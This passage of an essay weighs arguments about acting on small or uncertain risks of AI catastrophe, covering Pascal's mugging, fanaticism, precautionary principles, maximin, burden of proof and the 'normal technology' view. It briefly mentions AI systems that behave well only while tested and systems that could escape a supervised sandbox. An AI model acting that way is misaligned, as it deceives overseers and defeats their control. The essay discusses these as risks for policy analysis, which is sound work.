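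The philosopher Bradley Monton instead defends ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. But ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and we cannot ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of what might happen. Even under this version, creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

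Monton defends the policy by arguing that maximising expected value gives good results over many repetitions, and nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. Wilkinson grants that this argument has some force when people are deciding about their own lives. He thinks it has less force in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and their unlikely gambles will average out. His reply is weaker for human extinction than for most things, because everyone's efforts to prevent it are aimed at the same event.

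A further option is to penalise claims of vast influence. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* cites a comment that the economist Robin Hanson left on Yudkowsky's post in October 2007. The reasoning is that very few people can decide the fate of *N* others, so the probability that a particular stranger can do so should start at about 1/*N*. The expected number of lives at stake is then about one, whatever *N* is, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. But the penalty also leads to a kind of dogmatism. Even if the stranger tore open the sky and showed you his machine, you would still have to be almost certain that he was lying, because no evidence a person could gather would offset a penalty of one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

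The same penalty is much milder when applied to AI. If 10^16 people are still to come, fewer than one in a million of all the people who ever live are alive today, so it would be surprising if our generation decided whether the rest existed. But ordinary evidence can overcome odds of a million to one, and if humanity has a billion years ahead, we are near the beginning.

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a less abrupt solution. It requires us to prefer one option to another only if that option gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. This rule, called stochastic dominance, ranks few options by itself, but it ranks many more once we account for our uncertainty about the total value in the universe, because adding that uncertainty to both options can make a favourable gamble dominant. The rule then agrees with expected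 value in many cases without requiring anyone to take gambles that depend on sufficiently tiny probabilities. Wilkinson reports that, on Tarsney's argument, it would still favour many gambles with odds of one in a billion, and probably some with much longer odds.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks the drawbacks of all this avoidance outweigh its benefits. He accepts, for example, that it could be better to fund research with a 1-in-10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives than to spend the money on saving a life for certain. He answers the objection that this is absurd by arguing that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with 1 in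 a million.

His most original argument involves the Indus Valley civilisation, which flourished over 4,000 years ago. If you reject fanaticism, you regard some long shot as no better than a modest safe good. The total value of the world includes whatever happened in the Indus Valley, which you can't change, and you don't know how good or bad it was. If you think extreme values are likely enough, the long shot gives you at least as high a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and a higher chance of reaching some totals. By stochastic dominance, you must then prefer the long shot. Yet you know that if you learned how good or bad those events were, you would stop preferring it, whatever you learned.

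Fanatics end up in a similarly strange position. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a gamble that pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who holds this gamble and maximises expected value knows that, whatever it pays, they will want to swap the winnings for a new copy of the gamble, even though the copy is no better than the original. Fanatics also value any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good. A civilisation of fanatics would probably devote almost all its resources to looking for infinite value, even if it was nearly sure that infinite value was impossible.

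Neither side has a clean theory. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) argues that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that we can put decision theory aside when values become huge, as people have done for most of history. This is sensible advice for dealing with muggers, but it gives a government little help with AI unless someone can say roughly when decision theory stops being reliable.

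### How close AI risk comes to a mugging

Bostrom's 2013 paper comes uncomfortably close to a Pascal's mugging. It assumes 10^16 future lives, so it values a 1-in-100-million reduction in extinction risk at 100 million lives. By the same calculation, a project with a 1-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction would be better than one that was certain to save 99 million people. Anyone who chose the first project would let 99 million people die, with a 99.999999% chance of not preventing extinction either.

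Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses the same 10^16 lives to build a mugging without any magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger adds that the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish one in time, so the descendant must buy the stranger a pint. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. Together that is a 10^-15 chance of saving 10^16 lives, or ten lives in expectation for £2. The descendant objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early from some other cause, but the pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation.

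The stranger then points out that the same reasoning applies to everything Pascal does. Driving to one shop takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched danger in going to the other shop and suggests that the two cancel out. The stranger replies that they are very unlikely to cancel exactly, so a strict expected-value maximiser would have to choose a shop by its effect on the risk of human extinction.

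Most of the force of these examples comes from future lives. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, Balfour's pint saves eight millionths of a life in expectation. Wilkinson supposes that a malaria charity can prevent a death for $2,000. At that price, £2 would save more than a thousandth of a life, over a hundred times as much. An argument for AI safety based only on present lives therefore avoids this kind of mugging, because no one can promise to save more than those 8 billion.

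### The chance of making a difference

People worried about AI usually reply that p(doom) isn't tiny. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* says that people misapply the term to any case with high stakes, when a mugging also needs a very small probability. The median AI researcher puts p(doom) at 5%, so on this view the argument for acting on AI risk cannot be a Pascal's mugging.

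Some supporters of AI safety work think this reply uses the wrong probability, because it ignores how likely an action is to change the outcome. In a story that circulated on their forums in April 2026, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you doubt that he can, thinking it extremely unlikely, he answers that this is not a Pascal's mugging because the probability of hell is 50%.

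Nobody should find that persuasive. The probability that matters is the chance that handing over the wallet changes the result, and it is tiny however likely hell may be. In the terms of the basic argument, the mugging charge is about the risk reduction *d*, and quoting a high baseline *p* does not answer it. The probabilities of making a difference in the cases discussed so far, with two from an essay on elections, are very far apart:

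| Action | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|
| Paying Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Buying Balfour's pint | 1 in a quadrillion |
| The risk reduction in Bostrom's 2013 paper | 1 in 100 million |
| Spending a career on preventing a global catastrophe | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion |
| Volunteering in a US presidential campaign | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| The government programme imagined by Shulman and Thornley | at least 1 in 1,000 |

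The figures for campaigns and careers come from Wiblin's *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. He guesses that a talented person's chance of averting a major global catastrophe is only ten to a hundred times lower than a volunteer's chance of swinging an election. He has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may doubt that it is worth the trouble. He sees no point between the two cases at which we should stop trusting expected value.

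The comparison holds better for the size of the numbers than for the evidence behind them. Past vote totals give some idea of how often elections are close, whereas Wiblin's figure for careers is a guess. A vote also does some good even when it doesn't decide the election, because it changes the margin and helps keep democracy going. A safety researcher whose work turns out to be irrelevant may have achieved much less for the effort of a career.

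Wiblin's better argument is about groups. If people should ignore chances below some threshold, it may follow that one person should stay away from a project but a hundred people considering it together should go ahead. If 10,000 people each lowered the risk by one in a million, together they would lower it by a full percentage point, provided that their efforts didn't overlap. It would be odd to dismiss each contribution as a Pascal's mugging while accepting that the combined effort is worthwhile.

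The charge of Pascal's mugging is much weaker against a government than against one person. A government can regulate every developer in its territory and pay for thousands of researchers. If the risk is high, such a programme could fairly plausibly lower it by 0.1 percentage points, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 is too large for the charge to apply. It is far less obvious that any given reader of an essay about AI could do much. Governments also act on one-in-a-million risks, but when hundreds of millions of people each face such a risk independently, removing it will almost certainly save someone.

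Readers raised an important complication in response to the story of God's coin. The stranger in the alley can only help or do nothing, while an attempt to make AI safer might make catastrophe more likely. Many people in the field think that some respected safety projects have done that, though they disagree about which ones. The risk reduction *d* is therefore the chance of preventing a catastrophe *minus* the chance of causing one. If a project has a 3-in-a-million chance of preventing it and a 2-in-a-million chance of causing it, *d* is 1 in a million. Small errors in those two estimates would be enough to make *d* negative. This seems to me a more serious problem for long shots than fanaticism, because huge stakes multiply the harm as well as the benefit and so don't help us work out whether *d* is positive.

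### Probabilities with no evidence behind them

Some people who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging object, like Narayanan and Kapoor, to acting on a probability that has no evidence behind it. They don't think the probability is tiny. They see a resemblance to Pascal because he also tried to decide what to do by reasoning alone. Their objection would apply even if everyone agreed that expected value is the right rule.

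The Pascal's mugging objection reflects a reasonable worry. The leader of a cult can say that a monster will torture trillions of people unless you donate, and supporters of almost any political cause can describe how their opponents might ruin the whole future. If large stakes were enough to justify action, we would have to act on all of these claims. A case for acting on AI risk therefore needs evidence that its claims are more credible than these and that some proposed action would help.

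The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow made a related complaint after debating Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, in Montreal in April 2026. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow (2026) compares this to Pascal's wager and asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He writes that the world has already spent over $1.4 trillion on AI and that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants another $2–3 trillion. If superintelligence hasn't appeared after that, he argues, its believers can say that it needs more money.

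That money was spent on building AI, so the question suits investors better than Bengio, who wants to prevent a disaster. But prevention has a similar problem, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with almost any estimate of the risk. How much we learn from it depends on what people predicted. Three quiet years would be strong evidence against a 70% chance of extinction within three years, but almost no evidence against a 1% risk spread over a century. People who make the second kind of claim should be able to name other evidence that would change their minds.

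Doctorow doesn't expect present methods to produce intelligence, so his main disagreement with Bengio is about premise 1. Bengio wants to develop safe, open AI as an international public good, and Doctorow wants international public software to free other countries from American technology companies. Doctorow ends by proposing that they build the public software together now, and he promises to help with safe AI afterwards if superhuman AI still looks like a threat. For someone who shares his view of those companies, the offer would be worth accepting even if the risk from AI were zero. Bengio would also have to believe that there is time to build the software first.

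## The precautionary principle and worst-case rules

Bengio appealed to the precautionary principle when he said that the mere possibility of terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions. The principle is a family of rules that differ in how much harm and evidence they require, and in what a government should then do. A related rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, which appeals to people who distrust published estimates of p(doom).

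### The main versions

The most widely cited version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment. A government can still comply while doing nothing if it thinks no available measure is cost-effective.

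Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. They may invoke the principle if the evaluation leaves the risk uncertain but gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that it exceeds what their society has chosen to accept. They should take account of a minority view among scientists if the minority is credible and reputable. Officials then make a political decision, which may be to fund research, warn the public, ban the product or do nothing. Any measure must be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and stay open to review.

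The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives a stronger version. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on it at a meeting the network convened in the United States. It says that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken even if some cause ..." remain unproven. It sets no minimum level of harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) goes further and says that activities "should not proceed" when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood.

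| Version, weakest first | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty | Forbids one excuse for delay |
| European Commission | Above the level society accepts | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Permits proportionate measures |
| Wingspread Statement | Any threat to health or the environment | Incomplete proof of cause and effect | Requires precautions |
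| World Charter for Nature | Any adverse effect | Incomplete understanding | Forbids the activity |

This ranking is only approximate, and *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that ranking precautionary principles by strength makes little sense. For example, the Commission's version permits more than Rio's but requires more scientific work before anyone acts.

All four versions were written for health and the environment, so they apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, only by analogy. Human extinction would meet every version's threshold of harm. Under Rio's standard, a government could not reject cheap safety tests merely because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. The Commission's version would allow it to go further, because some reputable researchers take the risk seriously. Wingspread would require precautions for frontier AI, but also for a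 chatbot that gives bad dietary advice. The World Charter's rule would stop frontier development altogether, because developers do not fully understand the systems they build.

Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, doubts that we know enough about AI to apply the precautionary principle, because experts disagree so much. But the principle is meant for cases where experts disagree, so disagreement alone can't be a reason to set it aside. The principle does need some minimum of evidence, or the stranger in Balfour's pub could use it to get his pint. None of the four versions gives a number for that minimum.

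### The charge of incoherence

The American legal scholar Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong versions in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that they lead "in no direction at all", because both regulation and inaction create risks. The Wingspread rule requires restrictions on AI because AI might do terrible harm. But restrictions might also threaten human health by delaying a cure for a deadly disease, so the rule requires precautions against them too.

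Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and forget that regulation has side effects. They also fear dangers that come easily to mind. This last bias may make people fear AI too little, since nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. People can also be biased towards building AI. Ethics Unwrapped suggests that opponents of regulation may give immediate profits too much weight compared with distant, hypothetical harms. We can't tell from a list of biases which side has misjudged the risk.

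The objection holds against a rule that requires action against every threat of harm, but not against Rio, which requires no particular measure, or the Commission's version, which requires officials to compare action with inaction. Both avoid contradiction by leaving most of the decision to some other method.

In his later book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposes a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Under this rule, when a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators should leave a large margin of safety and choose the least costly way of achieving it. Limiting the rule to catastrophes removes most of the conflicts, because lesser harms, such as a late product launch, don't trigger it. The rule doesn't help when either choice could lead to a catastrophe.

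### Maximin and expected value

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers another repair in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), which Sunstein discusses at length in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Gardiner imagines two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second option looks much wiser. If you knew that the chance of getting shot was one in ten million, you might well prefer the first.

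Gardiner recommends maximin only under certain conditions. He takes the first three from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds the fourth:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that those people could hardly accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

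An example with invented numbers shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a government can either let developers build advanced AI or make them hold back.

| | If advanced AI is safe | If it is dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −900 | −900 |
| Hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Maximin favours holding back, because 10 is better than −900. If *p* is the probability that advanced AI is dangerous, the expected value of building is:

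100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p* = 100 − 1,000*p*

The expected value of building is more than 10, the value of holding back, whenever *p* is below 9%. At a risk of 5%, it is 50, so expected value favours building, while maximin favours holding back. Maximin would still favour holding back if the risk were one in a billion, or if safe AI were worth a million instead of 100.

Now suppose safe AI is worth only 12, so building it gains little. Expected value then favours holding back unless *p* is below about 0.2%. When the second condition holds, the two rules give the same answer at all but very low probabilities, and maximin is a reasonable shortcut for people who can't estimate *p*. But maximin gives no weight to the possible gains, which matter a great deal when they are large.

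*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes a middle course that gives worst cases extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. It argues that avoiding risk justifies precaution better than disliking unknown odds does. One simple rule for avoiding risk starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the *square* of its probability. At a 5% risk, this gives −900 + 0.95² × 1,000 = 2.5, which is too little to justify building. Someone using this rule would build only if the risk were below about 4.6%, compared with 9% for someone who follows expected value.

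### Whether AI meets the conditions

Hardly anyone could accept human extinction, so the third condition holds. The first is harder to judge. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that such ignorance exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, which doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

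Even so, Sunstein accepts that complete ignorance is rare. More often we can put the probability within a range, and sometimes the range is enough to decide between the options. In the payoff table, someone who knows only that the risk is between 1% and 5% can tell that building has the higher expected value, because the whole range is below 9%, but someone whose range is 1% to 30% can't tell. Estimates of AI risk vary at least that widely, so it is fair to say that we lack reliable probabilities, even though some estimates deserve more trust than others.

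The fourth condition reintroduces probability. As Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged it very unlikely. People who use maximin therefore need at least a rough estimate of probability to decide which worst cases count.

Whether the second condition holds depends on the precaution. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety, so a permanent ban clearly fails the condition. A requirement to test a system for a month before releasing it might pass. People do resist even cheap precautions, which counts against an objection Sunstein considers, that a rule confined to them is trivial because everyone would take them anyway. In 2024, the industry group Chamber of Progress complained that a California safety bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined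 threats". Rio's principle is a direct answer to that complaint if the bill's measures are cheap.

When a precaution is expensive, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much we would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would ban it, which seems foolish if society can easily absorb the loss. With AI, the worst case is far more serious, but the possible gains are larger too. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) adds that new technologies may offer a small or unknown chance of "miracles", the opposite of worst cases. A rule that considers only worst cases gives miracles no weight.

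Past uses of maximin are another reason to be cautious about it. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. Two examples don't refute a rule, but they show how easily careful people can underestimate the downsides of a precaution.

### Risks of total ruin

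In 2014, the essayist and risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors proposed a different rule, which reserves the precautionary principle for harm that could spread through an entire system and permanently destroy it. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, they argue that it is unjustifiable to expose a whole system to something we don't understand merely because existing models predict no harm, since the models may leave out whatever turns out to matter.

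One precautionary argument depends on risks being repeated. Ordinary losses partly even out over many bets, as Knight noted, but nobody recovers from ruin. A risk that seems worth taking once can therefore lead to almost certain ruin if people keep taking it. For example, if each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving 100 generations would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

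That calculation assumes the risk stays the same with each generation. If people learned enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total risk could never exceed 2%, however many generations they built. The argument is therefore much stronger against developers who keep taking the same risk than against those whose safety methods are improving.

Refusing to build AI can also leave people exposed to a repeated risk. If pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers together had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity, they would have about a 9.5% chance of doing so within a century. For someone who thinks AI would remove most of that danger, the ruin argument counts against waiting as well as against building.

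### A duty under international law

Most supporters of precaution say that governments should regulate AI, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges them to. They say that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment. They also argue that enough leading AI experts are alarmed for AI to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

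Druzin and colleagues also argue from the right to life. States have a duty not to kill people and a duty to protect them from threats to life, including threats from private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the main human rights treaties, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody has died. It has considered dangers that rising seas could pose in 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the risk from AI and set up a legal framework to control it, but they leave open what the rules should be. One attraction of relying on human rights is that courts and monitoring bodies already exist to hear complaints.

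Their own footnotes list reasons for doubt. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. One scholar they cite thinks that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach for environmental threats and didn't mention AI. The European Court of Human Rights has found duties to guard against potential dangers from waste sites and reservoirs, but engineers understand how those kill people far better than anyone understands how AI might. Extending these rulings to AI is a reasonable proposal for how the law might develop, but a court could easily decline to follow it.

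A more modest reading, on which precaution justifies regulation without requiring it, is easier to defend. In a case about asbestos, WTO judges ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. A country that restricted dangerous AI products could use similar reasoning if a trading partner complained.

Druzin and colleagues reply to critics who say that the certain benefits of AI outweigh a speculative danger. They point out that the Rio Declaration requires measures to be cost-effective, which means achieving a goal at the lowest cost, and doesn't require the benefits to exceed the costs. They also cite Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle. But in his 2024 essay, Sunstein recommends roughly comparing costs and benefits even when probabilities are missing, and he says that strict precaution would sacrifice the gains from AI.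 His work gives them good support for some regulation but much less for regulation regardless of cost.

### The innovation principle

Critics of the precautionary principle often appeal to an "innovation principle", under which governments should consider how a rule would affect innovation before adopting it. The strong forms of the two principles conflict because one is based on a presumption that a new technology is dangerous and the other on a presumption that it is beneficial. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* develops a framework from decision theory that reconciles the weak forms, and applies it to AI.

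A regulator can mistakenly block a safe technology or approve a dangerous one. Under a weak precautionary principle, regulators shouldn't ignore a possible danger just because it is unproven. A weak innovation principle adds that enthusiasm for safety is no reason to ignore the risk of blocking a safe technology. A regulator can accept both principles. If one mistake would clearly do much more expected harm, the regulator should avoid that one. If the comparison is close, it can be better to run a limited trial and find out more.

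The framework supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before a wider release. A sandbox works well for a medical chatbot, because a failure harms few people and the regulator can end the trial. It works poorly for the worst AI risks, because a system capable of escaping human control might not stay inside the trial, and one that behaves well under supervision might behave differently elsewhere.

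### When catastrophe could follow from either choice

The hardest objection to worst-case rules is that AI might prevent catastrophes as well as cause them. For example, it could help stop an engineered pandemic. If that pandemic is a realistic threat, the worst outcome of holding back in the payoff table falls below 10. It may be as low as −900, the same as for the other option, and then maximin ranks the two equally. The Anti-Catastrophe Principle has the same problem, since it would require a large margin of safety against both the catastrophes AI might cause and those it might prevent.

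One reply is that the two threats aren't equally realistic. Holding back would cause a catastrophe only if the pandemic struck during the delay, AI could stop it, and nothing else could. That's fair, but a catastrophe caused by AI also depends on several steps, as in Carlsmith's estimate. People who find one story far-fetched and the other obvious need to explain why.

Another reply is that governments can end a pause, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This argument favours short pauses over permanent bans, but it isn't decisive, because deaths from a pandemic during the pause would also be irreversible, and less careful developers elsewhere might use the time to get ahead.

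Governments can also look for options that lower both risks. They might allow specialised AI for designing vaccines while restricting general systems that could act on their own. The Wingspread participants similarly said that decisions must examine "the full range of alternatives". Their version of the principle looks less paralysing if there are more options than building everything or building nothing, though it still gives no rule for choosing when every option carries some risk.

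If no option avoids both threats, decision-makers have to compare their probabilities. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1% chance each year of killing most of humanity, and advanced AI would halve it. Delaying AI by five years then adds about 0.25 percentage points of risk (5 × 0.05). The delay lowers the total risk only if the extra time for safety research reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.25 points.

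The size of the loss does not affect this comparison, because a similar catastrophe is at stake on each side. There is therefore no need to decide how much future generations count or whether the stakes are infinite. But the comparison requires estimates of how much a delay would change each risk, and these are at least as hard to make as an estimate of p(doom). People who turned to worst-case rules because they distrusted such estimates would still have to rely on them here.

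## Who has to prove what

When nobody can estimate the risks well, people worried about AI tend to ask developers to prove that their systems are safe, and sceptics tend to ask those who are worried to prove that the systems are dangerous. Both sides call this the burden of proof, but the phrase covers three separate things, as a criminal trial shows. The prosecution must offer evidence first (lawyers call this the burden of production). Its evidence must leave no reasonable doubt (the standard of proof). The court presumes the defendant innocent until the verdict (the default).

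A drug manufacturer has to run trials and satisfy a regulator with the results before it can sell the drug. With most software, the company can sell first, and anyone who thinks the product is harmful has to show it. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring AI developers to produce evidence of safety but letting them keep selling while it reviews the evidence. The 2025 superintelligence statement is mainly about what is allowed before safety is established, since it would prohibit development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

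### How much evidence is enough

The standard of proof should depend on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $10 billion and prevent an accident that would cost $1 trillion. Imposing the restriction when no accident is coming wastes $10 billion. Failing to impose it when one is coming costs $990 billion, which is the $1 trillion loss minus the $10 billion saved.

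| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | No mistake | False alarm: $10 billion |
| Do not restrict | Missed threat: $990 billion | No mistake |

If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, restricting has the lower expected cost when *p* × 990 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 10. That gives a threshold of:

10 / (10 + 990) = 1%

If the restriction cost $500 billion, the two mistakes would be equally expensive and the threshold would be 50%. The threshold also rises if the restriction is less likely to prevent the accident. A $10 billion restriction with a one-in-ten chance of preventing it saves $100 billion in expectation, so failing to adopt it costs a net $90 billion and the threshold is 10%.

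Acting on a claim can require much less evidence than believing it. Sceptics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which is good advice about what to believe. But someone who starts by giving the accident a 1-in-1,000 chance needs only evidence about ten times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't to reach the 1% threshold for acting. To conclude that the accident will probably happen, they would need evidence about a thousand times as likely.

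The starting probability matters just as much. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million needs evidence about ten thousand times as likely if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't to reach 1%. Two people can therefore accept the same threshold and the same evidence and still disagree about whether to act. The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the burden of proof has shifted to anyone who claims that AI cannot do some human task. Recent progress supports that, but AI's ability to do a job is not evidence that it will cause a catastrophe.

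### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the fullest statement of the sceptics' case. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades as people reorganised their work. They expect people to remain in control of AI without drastic government action.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and more measurements settled whether it would hit. The chance of a nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers never intended, a speculative risk like the asteroid, because the argument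 for it relies on assumptions that researchers can test.

One such assumption is that companies would give great power to a system that takes instructions too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the possibility that a system only appears well behaved during testing. They regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

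A reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI risk is more like nuclear war, since it depends on billions of future choices about how to use AI. A 2% risk counts the same in an expected-value calculation under either classification, but the classification does affect when to act. Waiting is more attractive if research will soon settle the question, provided the answer arrives before the danger. Astronomers had seven years to study YR4, but nobody knows how much time AI researchers have.

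Narayanan and Kapoor earlier objected, on grounds of liberty, to restrictions that a government can't justify, and here they extend that objection to restrictions based on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Paying for research into defences restricts nobody, so it needs less justification than requiring a licence to build a model. They still prefer policies that would do no harm if the assumptions behind them were wrong, so a restriction could fail their test even if it had a positive expected value.

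### When intervention is extraordinary

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what they said about jobs but thought the dangers of AI justified "extraordinary" regulation, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) offers three criteria for calling an intervention extraordinary:

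1. It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that someone expects and not harm that has already occurred. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists.
2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration.

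The more of these criteria an intervention meets, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and call American export controls on chips modest. They are much more worried about nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They think it would eventually require licences for new models and limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They want people who support extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

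They point to earlier restrictions that now look excessive. The US government imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, software tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding security flaws, and defenders have used them to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Governments could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They think restrictions on models would gain only a few months, because public models are close behind the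 best private ones. They concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and its criteria are less strict for rules meant to prevent loss of control of AI. If a developer's own system causes a disaster without any criminal's help, the developer is directly responsible, so the second criterion doesn't apply. The third doesn't apply either if a legislature passes the rule in the ordinary way. Such a rule would still be precautionary, but Kapoor and Narayanan's test would be easier for it to meet than for an emergency order against misuse.

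Resilience has limits when the harm is extreme. Security improved after 15-year-olds were able to bring down major shopping sites, but nobody could learn from human extinction. Measures such as DNA screening avoid this problem because they can prevent the first disaster.

Their position now includes an explicit exception. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with past progress, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If agents later succeed, that would be evidence against the framework, so its supporters have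 at least said what might change their minds.

### Popular reasons for dismissing the risk

Other sceptics argue that existential risk from AI needs little attention. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three arguments common in the press and find weaknesses in each.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, partly by increasing investment in AI and letting technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the investment, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same month he vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This shows that politicians can still act on present harms, but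 not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

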